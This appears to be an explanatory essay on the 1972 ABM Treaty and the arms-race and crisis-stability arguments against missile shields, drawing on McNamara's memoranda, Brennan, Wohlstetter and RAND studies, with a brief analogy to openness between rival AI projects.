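# The ABM Treaty's case for mutual vulnerability, and whether it applies to AI systems

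## What did the ABM Treaty forbid, and what ideas lie behind it?

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their territories against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. It allowed each country only a very small ABM system, meaning radars and interceptors intended to destroy incoming ballistic missiles or their warheads. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It entered into force that October and lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

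The treaty was a strange one for enemies to sign, because each had enough nuclear weapons to wreck the other and each agreed to leave its own people exposed to them. American critics kept raising this point. Spring (1998), in *The ABM*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described the thinking behind the treaty as a policy to keep both countries "essentially defenseless against nuclear attack".

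In the preamble to the ABM Treaty (1972), the two governments gave two separate reasons for limiting ABM systems. They said the limits would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in offensive arms and would lower the risk of nuclear war.

### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, such as a Soviet salvo against American missiles in their silos. A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive, such as missiles launched from an American submarine at sea. Both governments worked to ensure that some of their forces would survive a first strike. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara, who ran the Pentagon for most of the 1960s, noted that the Soviet Union was putting its new SS-11 missiles into hardened and dispersed silos,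 and took this as a sign that the Soviets were worried about an American first strike.

Assured destruction is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a first strike. A country that loses 900 of its 1,000 missiles still has it if the remaining 100 can reach the attacker's largest cities. *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, a National Academies chapter written during the missile-defence debate of the mid-1980s, reports that McNamara began to argue in 1964 that stability between the superpowers should rest on this ability. It adds that American officials assumed the Soviet Union would acquire it too. Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each side can devastate the other in retaliation and neither can prevent it.

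Damage limitation means reducing one's own losses in a war, for example by shooting down warheads headed for a city or destroying enemy bombers on the runway. American planners also wanted this. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966), a memorandum on American nuclear forces, lists assured destruction and damage limitation as the two basic capabilities those forces should have. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* puts first a deterrent able to destroy the attacker "as a viable society", and second, forces to limit the damage at home if deterrence fails through accident or miscalculation.

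One country's damage limitation weakens the other's assured destruction, though each aim sounds sensible by itself. If the United States could have saved its cities from Soviet retaliation, the Soviet Union would have lost what deterred an American attack. The same weapons can also serve both aims. McNamara told Johnson that a force built only for assured destruction would also have a substantial ability to limit damage, presumably because many missiles that can hit a city can also hit a missile base.

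A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each with its own target, so a single missile can strike three cities or three silos. A diagram in Scientific American shows how, after the booster burns out, a manoeuvrable platform called the "bus" releases the warheads one after another and, against a defended country, would scatter decoys among them.

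These terms have always been less precise than they look. RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy*, whose author claimed to have invented the distinction between first and second strikes, says that for professionals many such concepts "bristle with ambiguities".

### Two kinds of stability

Strategists who call a nuclear standoff stable may mean crisis stability or arms-race stability. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, adopts a common definition that combines the two. It defines crisis stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability as the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force.

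An arms race and an incentive to strike first can each exist without the other. If two rivals each add a missile submarine every year, they are racing, but neither could hope to find and sink the other's fleet in one blow, so neither has much reason to shoot in a crisis. If they instead keep just ten missiles each, all in the open at a single base, they are not racing, but whoever fires first in a crisis might disarm the other completely.

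One argument against missile shields is that they fuel arms races, because a country facing a shield will build more missiles to get through it. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon", as the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made a similar argument to Congress after the treaty was signed. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, from the National Security Archive, quotes his briefing, in which he argued that a ceiling on defences reduces the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons.

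In a crisis, the argument goes, a mediocre shield is most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose a shield can stop 100 warheads and the rival has 1,000 single-warhead missiles. The shield would hardly matter against a full attack, but if a first strike destroyed 900 of the missiles, the shield could stop the remaining 100.

### How an ABM system works, and what defeats it

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) into three phases and gives the length of each. The rocket engines burn during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes. During midcourse, the warhead coasts through space along with spent rocket parts and anything else the missile has released. This takes about 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. In the terminal phase,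 the warhead falls through the atmosphere from a height of about 100 km in less than a minute. A defence can try to hit the missile or its warhead in any of the three phases.

Safeguard, the American system at the time of the treaty, had two types of interceptor, so it could try twice to destroy an incoming warhead. A long-range radar detected the warhead several thousand miles from its target and predicted its path. A second radar, at the missile site, then took over the tracking and steered the interceptors. The first interceptor, Spartan, had a range of several hundred kilometres and carried a nuclear warhead of several megatons, so it could destroy its target in space without passing close to it. The second, Sprint, was a very fast missile with a range of 40 km and a much smaller nuclear warhead, meant for warheads that got past Spartan and entered the atmosphere. According to the National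 Academies, the computers had about 10 to 20 minutes to interpret the radar signals, tell warheads from decoys, predict trajectories, assign interceptors, guide them and detonate them. They would have had to do this amid nuclear explosions whose effects nobody understood well.

Decoys are the oldest difficulty for missile defence. In the near-vacuum of space, light and heavy objects follow the same path, so a metal-coated plastic balloon can fly beside a warhead and look much like it to radar and infrared sensors. In the 1980s, supporters of missile defence made the fair point, reported by the National Academies, that a decoy good enough to fool several kinds of sensor at once would weigh almost as much as a real warhead. But the American Physical Society explains that the attacker can instead put the warhead inside a balloon, so that it resembles the decoys, or give every object a different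 shape and temperature, so that the defender does not know what a warhead should look like.

Waiting until warheads enter the atmosphere helps the defender, because air strips away light decoys. Sprint was designed to intercept warheads at this stage. But an interceptor with a 40 km reach protects only a small area, so covering a whole country would take a great many of them. This kind of defence suits missile silos far better than cities, because silos occupy little space and a defender can tolerate losing some of them.

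An attacker can also saturate a defence by sending more targets than it can handle. In Nike-Zeus, an American design of the 1950s, each tracking radar could follow only one target at a time, so engaging more targets required more radars, according to *NIKE-X System*, a technical history. Later radars could follow many objects at once, but MIRVs let the attacker add warheads without adding rockets. *DDRE BMD Assessment* (1961), a Pentagon study, had already found that Nike-Zeus could very probably destroy missiles that arrived slowly, a few at a time. But it called the outlook for defending cities "bleak", because the Soviet Union could buy decoys and extra warheads for less than the United States would have to pay to counter them.

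A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere leaves a cloud of ionised gas that weakens and bends radar signals, an effect called radar blackout. By the American Physical Society's figures, a one-megaton explosion at 400 km would create a region more than 400 km across, which within 15 minutes would stretch from below 300 km to nearly 1,000 km in altitude. Pentagon research in 1963 found tracking errors averaging 4 km at ultra-high frequencies, even with much smaller and thinner clouds. Radars at higher frequencies are affected less. An attacker could cause a blackout on purpose, and Safeguard's own nuclear interceptors would have made it worse. The attacker could also aim at the radars themselves, which were few and easy to damage, and no interceptor could find its target without them.

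No country has tried any of this in a nuclear war, so the evidence comes from physics, tests and cost estimates. It mostly favours the attacker, and the American Physical Society judges that engineers have since addressed some of the problems without solving them. According to the same study, a shield against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, because a single warhead over a large city could kill a million people, but it starts to affect the rival's plans immediately. This partly explains why two governments would ban systems that might not have worked.

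### The treaty, article by article

In Article I, the treaty's central promise, each party undertook not to deploy ABM systems "for a defense of the territory of its country", not to provide a base for such a defence, and not to defend any individual region except as Article III allowed. The ban on providing a base was meant to guard against breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to a banned capability before the rival can respond. Much of the rest of the treaty has the same purpose.

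Article III let each country keep two deployment areas, each with a radius of 150 km, one centred on its capital and the other containing ICBM silos. Each area could hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A country could have at most six radar complexes around its capital, each no more than 3 km across, and at most two large radars and eighteen smaller ones at its missile field. The parties also agreed, in a statement attached to the treaty and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), that the centres of the two areas must be at least 1,300 km apart. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, this separation was meant to stop the two areas from merging into an effective regional defence or the beginnings of a national one.

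Article V banned the kinds of system that could most easily spread over a whole country. Neither party could develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. The article also banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly, since either ability would have greatly weakened a limit of 100 launchers. The ban on development was hard to verify because neither government could see inside the other's laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the parties understood this ban to begin when a component left the laboratory for field testing.

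The treaty also addressed weapons nobody had built yet. Article II defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. According to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), another agreed statement obliged the parties to discuss specific limits if systems based on other physical principles appeared.

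Article VI covered equipment that was not built as an ABM system but could be turned into one. Each party promised not to give such missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and not to test them in that role. The Soviet Union had more than 10,000 interceptor missiles deployed against aircraft, by the National Academies' count in the 1980s. If engineers had been able to upgrade those to hit ballistic missiles, the country would already have had a national missile defense. The article also required any future early-warning radar to be on the edge of the national territory and face outward, because a radar deep in the interior could direct interceptors over the country as well as warn of an attack.

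Under Article XII, each side would check the other's compliance using "national technical means of verification". The treaty never mentions satellites, but the phrase covered them, along with other systems for gathering technical intelligence. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification, although neither had to change its existing construction practices. According to the Arms Control Association, no earlier treaty had forbidden such interference.

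Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two sides could raise doubts about compliance, sort out unintended interference with verification, volunteer information and consider changes in the strategic situation. Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The party had to give six months' notice and say what those events were. The United States used this clause in December 2001. Six months gave the other side little time to prepare, because a major weapon takes a decade to develop and deploy.

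### From two sites to one

On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut each country's permitted areas from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose the missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each could switch once to the other kind of site if it dismantled its existing system, but it had to give notice in a year when the treaty came up for its five-yearly review. The protocol came into force on 24 May 1976 (United Nations *Treaty Series*, 1977).

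By then the American site had already closed. The United States activated it in October 1975 and shut it down within months because, according to the Arms Control Association, it cost too much to run for the little protection it offered. The interceptors at Grand Forks would have protected American retaliatory forces but left American cities as exposed as before. The interceptors around Moscow covered the capital and its people, so they reduced, if only slightly, what an American second strike could threaten.

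Under the treaty, each government left most of its cities open to the other's missiles and its defence sites open to inspection by the other's satellites. States with rival AI projects face a similar choice between hardening their data centres against spies and saboteurs and leaving them within reach. AI agents that deal with one another might hide their code or show it. Whether the nuclear reasoning applies in these cases depends on when, in general, a party gains by staying open to harm or inspection.

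## Why would a missile shield start an arms race?

The argument assumes that both governments need assured destruction and will pay to keep it. If the United States builds a shield, fewer Soviet warheads would get through in retaliation, so the Soviet Union adds weapons until enough would get through again. American cities are then about as exposed as before, and the United States may respond by enlarging the shield or its own missile force. Both countries spend a great deal without becoming safer.

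The number of weapons the rival must add to offset a shield depends on what share of them would survive a first strike. Suppose the shield can stop 100 warheads, and a first strike would destroy nine in ten of the rival's single-warhead missiles in their silos. To have 100 more warheads left for retaliation, the rival needs 1,000 more silo missiles. If it buys mobile missiles instead, and eight in ten of those would survive, it needs only 125.

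### McNamara's numbers

Late in 1966 Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to build Nike-X, an ABM system using the Spartan and Sprint interceptors that later went into Safeguard. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it. Congress had already voted about $168 million to prepare for production, and the Soviet Union was building interceptor sites around Moscow. In his draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara advised against using Nike-X to defend American cities from a Soviet attack.

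McNamara compared two versions of the shield. The lighter one had 1,200 Spartan interceptors covering the whole continental United States and 1,100 Sprint interceptors around the 25 largest cities, for $9.9 billion. The heavier one had the same number of Spartans but 7,300 Sprints around 50 cities, for $19.4 billion. He warned that such estimates usually turned out 50 to 100 percent too low. He thought a cost of $40 billion over ten years was more likely, partly because people in places left out, such as Tampa and Sacramento, would ask why their taxes were protecting New York.

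The memorandum estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976, first with the Soviet forces that American intelligence projected, and then with extra Soviet mobile missiles added in response to the shield.

| American shield | Soviet response | US deaths if the Soviets strike first (millions) | US deaths if the US strikes first (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 80 |
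| 25 cities, $9.9 billion | None | 15 | 15 |
| 25 cities, $9.9 billion | 200 mobile missiles | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities, $19.4 billion | None | 10 | 5 |
| 50 cities, $19.4 billion | 650 mobile missiles | 75 | 70 |

If the Soviet Union did not react, the shield would save lives very cheaply. The 25-city version, with the bomber defences and fallout shelters it required, would cost at least $10.5 billion and save 85 million lives, or roughly $120 a life. McNamara called the assumption of no reaction "most unrealistic". The estimates also depended on the interceptors working well, and excluded deaths from firestorms, disease and the collapse of ordinary life.

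American planners worried mainly about a Soviet first strike, while Soviet planners worried about an American one. McNamara therefore thought the Soviets' actions would depend on the last column, which shows how many Americans Soviet retaliation could still kill: 80 million without a shield, 15 million with the 25-city version and 5 million with the 50-city version. A Soviet general looking at those figures would conclude that the deterrent was gone, even if no American leader intended to attack.

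McNamara told President Johnson that an American missile shield would start an arms race. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), he said it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not react, and he predicted two decades of escalation costing each side $30 to $40 billion.

After the Soviet response, the last column is back to 75 or 70 million, close to where it began. The other column supports McNamara's argument less well. He wrote that the damage from a Soviet attack "would not be reduced in any meaningful sense", yet by his own estimate the 50-city shield would still save 25 million Americans if the Soviets struck first after adding 650 missiles. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn recall in *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (1972) that he had called the difference between 30 and 60 percent fatalities "vital" in a 1962 interview. He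 did have grounds for discounting the 25 million. He warned that small changes in forces or in the pattern of attack would shift the results a lot, and the Soviet Union could have added more than 650 missiles. Still, the table is better evidence that the shield would be poor value and start a race than that it would achieve nothing.

### What it would cost to cancel the shield

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on defence. McNamara calculated it for Soviet mobile missiles. He gave five ratios because he did not know how many American deaths the Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten.

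| US deaths the Soviets think enough to deter (millions) | Soviet cost per US dollar spent on the shield |
|---|---|
| 22 | $0.25 |
| 33 | $0.50 |
| 44 | $1.00 |
| 55 | $1.25 |
| 66 | $1.67 |

If the Soviet leaders were satisfied with being able to kill 22 million Americans, the United States would have to spend four dollars on defense for every Soviet dollar, and it could hardly win such a race. If they wanted to be able to kill 66 million, they would have to spend more than the United States. Someone who believed the lower figure would drop the shield at once, whereas someone who believed the higher one might think that the richer country should build it and let the other go broke trying to keep up.

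McNamara's own beliefs about retaliation put him near the bottom of the table. His standard for American forces, quoted in the notes of the Austin meeting, was the ability to kill 20 to 30 percent of the Soviet people and destroy half of Soviet industry. The same share of the American population in the mid-1970s would be about 44 to 66 million people, and at that level the Soviet cost equals or exceeds the American one. He also said in Austin that the Soviets would have to get back to being able to kill something like 80 million Americans. His ratios imply that, at the level of retaliation he expected the Soviets to restore, offsetting the shield would cost them more than building it would cost the United States.

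His warning about costs weakens this point. If the shield cost twice its estimate, the Soviet cost in the last row would fall from $1.67 to about 83 cents per American dollar, though Soviet missiles could have run over budget too. But the argument holds even if the response was expensive, as long as the Soviet government would pay whatever retaliation cost. McNamara assumed it would because he took the same view himself, writing that the United States must have assured destruction regardless of the expense.

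The Joint Chiefs doubted this. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, told President Johnson that nobody could predict the Soviet reaction with confidence. He expected the cost of responding to divert Soviet resources, and he noted that splitting a missile's payload among several warheads would reduce its total explosive power. General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff, added that there were limits on how far the Soviet Union could respond. McNamara answered that an Air Force study and a National Intelligence Estimate had both indicated that the Soviet Union would have to respond.

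Later in the meeting, General John McConnell of the Air Force used the same arithmetic to argue for a new American missile. He said that $2.5 million spent on offence could make the Soviets spend $80 million on defence. McNamara replied that he had been telling the generals the same thing about the ABM system.

### The American answer to a Soviet shield

The memorandum also contained a real case of action and reaction, in which the United States was reacting to the Soviet Union. A year earlier, McNamara's department had proposed new offensive programmes in case the Soviet threat proved greater than it expected. They included faster development of Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile; production of Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three MIRVs; and new penetration aids, meaning decoys and other devices that help warheads get past a defence. The United States had already spent about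 $1.2 billion developing penetration aids over five or six years. McNamara wrote that more Soviet damage limitation would require more American investment in assured destruction, and that this was "precisely what we are now doing".

American officials were unsure how extensive the Soviet missile shield was. The system around Moscow was clearly meant to stop ballistic missiles, and was expected to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. The Soviets were also building a second system, which the Americans called Tallinn, across the country's north-western approaches and in a few other places. American analysts had counted at least 22 complexes. Some thought Tallinn was meant to shoot down high-flying bombers, which fitted the layout of the sites and the weakness of the local radars. Others found this odd, because Tallinn could not have stopped the low-flying B-52s the United States actually had,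 and they suspected that it had at least some ability against missiles. Analysts knew very little about its interceptor. McNamara decided to plan as if the Soviet Union would have some sort of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s.

So part of the American build-up responded to what may have been only air defence. McConnell argued in Austin that the Soviet defences had not been wholly wasted, since they had forced the United States to spend heavily to be sure its weapons would get through. McNamara replied that "we have over-reacted", and that the defences had not saved Soviet lives. The two men disagreed, but both remarks help to explain why even a poor shield can feed an arms race. New missiles take years to build, so planners have to respond to the shield they fear the rival will have by then.

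Fear of a nationwide Soviet shield cannot have been the only motive for the American buildup, though. The hedge was also meant to guard against Soviet MIRVs, which could have destroyed American missiles in their silos. And McNamara was already buying more than he thought necessary before anyone was arguing about Tallinn. In December 1962, according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he told President Kennedy that his approach was to take the reasonable requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that. The number of American warheads also kept growing after the treaty had ruled out a nationwide Soviet shield.

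### The speech that argued against a shield and announced one

McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that a build-up of offensive or defensive weapons by either country, or even a realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the two countries intended. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reported that a heavy shield would cost about $40 billion. McNamara said it would not significantly improve security, because the Soviets could saturate it.

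The extract published as *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) helps explain why the reactions would tend to be large. McNamara said that planners must assume a "worst plausible case" about the rival's forces and intentions. He also said that 400 one-megaton weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry, and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. If both governments insist on margins like that, each will see the other's margin as a threat.

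He then announced that the United States would build a $5 billion shield against China. Pentagon officials expected China to have between 10 and 50 crude intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s. Those could kill 5 to 10 million Americans without a shield and fewer than a million with one. The United States could reasonably treat China differently from the Soviet Union, because China was much poorer and was starting from nothing, so it could not easily add missiles to cancel the shield.

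There were also political reasons. Johnson had asked twice in Austin for a middle ground, and McNamara had offered a limited system as a fallback. He estimated then that about 40 percent of Congress would strongly favour an ABM system and 25 percent would oppose it. Some people also saw the thin shield as something to bargain with. Time's *Defense* reported that Mike Mansfield, the Senate Democratic leader, hoped it might lead to negotiations.

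Interceptors bought to stop Chinese missiles would also stop some Soviet ones. McNamara's memorandum had estimated that a thin system would reduce American deaths from Soviet retaliation in 1974 from 80 million to 65 million, until the Soviets made a "limited and low-cost" response. McNamara also acknowledged that there would be strong pressure to expand the system against the Soviet Union, and urged the country to resist it. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long". If potential alone triggers reactions, as McNamara had just told his audience, Soviet planners had good reason to react to this shield too. The treaty later addressed this problem by banning even a base for a national defence.

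### Brennan's case for defence

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, thought this had the government's priorities backwards. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians", he argued in 1969, a line that The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* quotes with approval. His article in *Foreign Affairs* that year relied on estimates McNamara himself had released. According to these estimates, certain hypothetical wars in the mid-1970s would kill 120 million Americans without a shield, but 10 to 40 million with one costing $10 to $20 billion. With the shield, perhaps 90 percent of the population might survive, and the economy might recover within five to ten years.

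Brennan also had a moral objection, which he, Boylan and their colleagues set out at length. If each superpower allowed the other to bury nuclear mines under its cities, the mines should deter an attack much as missiles do, yet most citizens would be outraged to learn that their government had agreed to this. Brennan thought it wrong to build a permanent system designed to kill millions of innocent people if it ever failed. He would tolerate one only as a temporary measure while looking for a way out.

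McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that any real political leader would see even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". If so, a shield that reduced the toll from 120 million to 40 million would hardly change what leaders dared to do. This is a good point about deterrence, but Brennan was asking what happens if deterrence fails, and then saving 80 million lives matters a great deal. Bundy's point also conflicts with McNamara's argument. If ten bombs are enough to deter, the Soviet Union did not need to restore its ability to kill 80 million Americans, and it could have chosen not to respond to a leaky shield.

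Brennan's figures are weak because they hold Soviet forces constant. In McNamara's memorandum, most of the saving disappears once the Soviets respond. Brennan proposed limiting offensive missiles by agreement and letting both countries build defences. He argued that to get the same safety from cuts alone, the United States would want to inspect Soviet territory more closely than the Soviets would accept. With a thick shield, a few hidden missiles would matter less, so the United States would need less inspection.

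Jerome Wiesner, a prominent opponent of the ABM system, conceded that it might be "a good thing" if both sides froze their offensive weapons. He did not believe they would, because he expected somebody to argue sooner or later that the other side's improved defences called for more missiles. Boylan and colleagues answered that nobody had tried and that Wiesner's pessimism might prove self-fulfilling, but neither they nor Wiesner had any evidence.

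### Wohlstetter's evidence

By the 1970s many American writers argued that the Pentagon habitually exaggerated Soviet plans, overbuilt in response and so drove the Soviet Union to build more. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged this argument in a 1976 essay, "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?", reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). He compared 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, which secretaries of defense gave Congress between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviets actually deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and even the top of the range reached the true figure only nine times.

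Wohlstetter rejected critics' claim that the forecasts had at least got better. He said they only appeared to, because each new forecast of the total included more missiles that analysts could already see. Suppose a forecaster says every year that the rival will add 10 missiles, and every year the rival adds 100. In the tenth year the forecast total is 910 and the real one is 1,000, so the forecast seems 91 percent accurate even though it still predicts only a tenth of that year's new missiles. When Wohlstetter counted only silos that had not yet been started when each forecast was made, the forecasts averaged about a third of what the Soviets went on to build.

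American spending did not fit the theory either. In 1976 dollars, the budget for strategic forces fell from $32.6 billion in fiscal year 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976. The United States also dismantled most of its defences against bombers, going from more than 8,000 aircraft and missiles in 1959 to less than a seventh of that by 1972. Soviet missile numbers rose sharply in the same years. If shields make a rival build, dismantling most of one should have slowed the Soviets more than it did, although defences against bombers gave them no reason to want more missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk, Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, observed that the Soviets kept building whether the United States was adding weapons or slowing down.

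The Soviets may have been reacting late. McNamara's memorandum projected 6,931 American missile warheads for 1976 against at most 1,608 Soviet ones, so they had a long way to catch up. But that does not explain why, by Wohlstetter's account, they ended up with 50 percent more missile launchers than the Americans. Falling budgets are also weaker evidence than they look, because a missile costs most while a government is developing and buying it, and it can then stay in its silo for a long time.

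Wohlstetter conceded that the United States had moved from bombs dropped by aircraft to missiles largely in response to the growth of Soviet air defences, so a shield had provoked a reaction. Consistent with McNamara's argument, the Americans restored their ability to get through, but they spent less and cut the total explosive power of their arsenal in the process. This supports the claim that a capable rival will cancel a shield, though it counts against the claim that both sides must end up poorer.

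Wohlstetter's evidence leaves McNamara's prediction untested, because the United States never built the shield that was supposed to provoke the Soviets. The same limit applies to more recent work in Wohlstetter's line. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank sceptical of the action-reaction theory, found American actions that the Soviets ignored and Soviet build-ups that followed American restraint, but no case in which the United States was the lead cause of an arms race of this kind. That finding is still consistent with the best-documented case from 1966, in which the Soviet Union built the shield and the United States added the warheads.

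## Why would a missile shield make a crisis more dangerous?

The second argument against missile shields concerns crises, when leaders may have only hours to decide. A shield far too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival has left after a first strike. Its owner would then have less to fear from striking first. The rival would know this, and in a crisis it might feel pressed to strike first itself. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2025), counts this worry among the reasons why the United States has long chosen to remain vulnerable to Russian and Chinese attack.

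In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other, equally afraid, is about to. *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems* (O'Neill, 1987) similarly defined crisis instability as the danger of war that comes from each side's fear of an imminent attack by the other.

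### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two rivals have 1,000 warheads each. A first strike by either destroys 800 of the other's warheads and leaves 200 for retaliation. If n warheads get through to a country, they destroy a share of it equal to 1 − exp(−n/100). The first 100 destroy about 63 percent, the next 100 destroy about 63 percent of what remains, and so on. The rivals have identical shields, which stop a fixed number of warheads headed for cities but don't protect missiles.

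A country that strikes first is hit by the 200 warheads that survive its attack, minus those its shield stops, while a country that is struck first is hit by 1,000, minus the same number stopped by its shield. The gain from striking first is the difference between the losses in these two cases.

| Warheads each shield stops | Loss if you strike first | Loss if the rival strikes first | Gain from striking first |
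|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 150 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 950 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without shields, the side that strikes first is ruined almost as thoroughly as the side that waits. A shield that can stop 200 warheads fully protects the side that strikes first but does almost nothing for the side that waits. The gain from striking first stays high through the middle of the table and disappears only when each shield can stop the rival's whole arsenal.

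Even if striking first has an advantage, leaders who wait may lose nothing, so the choice depends on how likely they think a rival attack is. Without shields, striking first has the lower expected loss only if they are more than 86 percent sure that the rival is about to strike. With shields that stop 150 warheads, the threshold falls to 39 percent, and with shields that stop 200, any suspicion is enough. In the 150-warhead case, an American president who saw a 30 percent chance of a Soviet attack would wait. But the president would also know that Soviet leaders, making the same calculation, would strike once they thought an American attack was 39 percent likely, and that every American alert raised their estimate. This would give the president reason to think a Soviet attack was more likely than 30 percent.

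A one-sided shield has a similar effect. If only the United States can stop 150 warheads, the American gain from striking first is 0.61. The Soviet gain stays at 0.14, but Soviet leaders have more reason to expect an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for the US Congress, suggests that they might then strike first to reduce the damage, or to use up American interceptors so that their remaining missiles would pose a greater threat. But the study adds that the American advantage should make crises safer if Soviet leaders could be persuaded that the United States would never strike first.

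The example's most important simplification is that the attacker's 1,000 warheads destroy both the missiles and the cities. Suppose instead that the attacker must use 800 warheads to destroy 800. Each side then has 200 left to use against cities, so striking first gains nothing, however many warheads the shields stop. MIRVs bring the gain back, because one attacking warhead can destroy a missile that carries several. If 500 warheads are enough to destroy 800, the attacker has 500 left for cities, and the gain is 0.13 without shields, 0.58 when they stop 150 warheads and 0.95 when they stop 200. It then falls to zero when they stop 500. The crisis argument is therefore much stronger against forces that put many warheads on a few vulnerable missiles.

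The example also assumes that only a fifth of the victim's force survives. This was about right for American silos in the 1980s. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Pentagon estimated that part of the Soviet SS-18 missile force could destroy more than 80 percent of them. But the United States also had submarines at sea, and bombers that would have been hard to destroy in the same attack as the silos. If Soviet missiles were timed to hit the silos and the bomber bases together, many bombers could take off once the United States detected the first launches. If missiles from nearby submarines hit the bases first, the United States could launch its land-based missiles before their silos were hit. If 600 warheads survive in the example instead of 200, a shield that stops 150 leaves a gain of only 0.01, and the danger is greatest with shields that stop about 600.

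The example makes the danger look too small because each shield in it works equally well against a first strike and a retaliation. A government can plan and coordinate a first strike much better than a retaliation, so a real shield would probably do better against the retaliation.

### What the formal studies found

RAND analysts worked on this problem through the second half of the 1980s, after Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative revived the idea of a national shield. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited, much as the table does, but they used the superpowers' actual forces. They found no undue incentive to strike first. They also warned that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapon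 and how they were based mattered more. In the example, too, the danger depends on how many warheads survive, and a small arsenal of exposed missiles can leave fewer survivors than a large one.

Two RAND studies dealt with shields directly, *Strategic defenses and first-strike stability* (Wilkening and Watman, 1986) and *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (Kent and DeValk, 1986). Kent and DeValk's conclusion seems to contradict the table. They assumed that the superpowers kept their existing ballistic missiles and added defences that could survive an attack. On that assumption, the United States could reach a nearly complete shield without passing through a period in which either side had a great incentive to strike first. But a stable transition became less likely if the defences were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy silos but did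 no more to protect their own missiles.

The example helps reconcile the two results. If a first strike could destroy none of the rival's warheads, the two losses would be equal at every level of shield, and a government would never gain by striking first. A shield over cities is dangerous when combined with vulnerable missiles, so a government that made its missiles safe before building the shield could build it with less risk. Kent and DeValk considered only ballistic missiles, so their result does not cover bombers or cruise missiles.

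Four years later, Kent and Thaler (1990) were less hopeful in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. They judged the existing balance robust, but found that a nationwide shield would generally erode it if either superpower built one to compete with the other's missiles. Any move to a world dominated by defences would depend on both sides keeping effective bomber forces, presumably because a missile shield does not stop bombers, so each side could still use them to retaliate.

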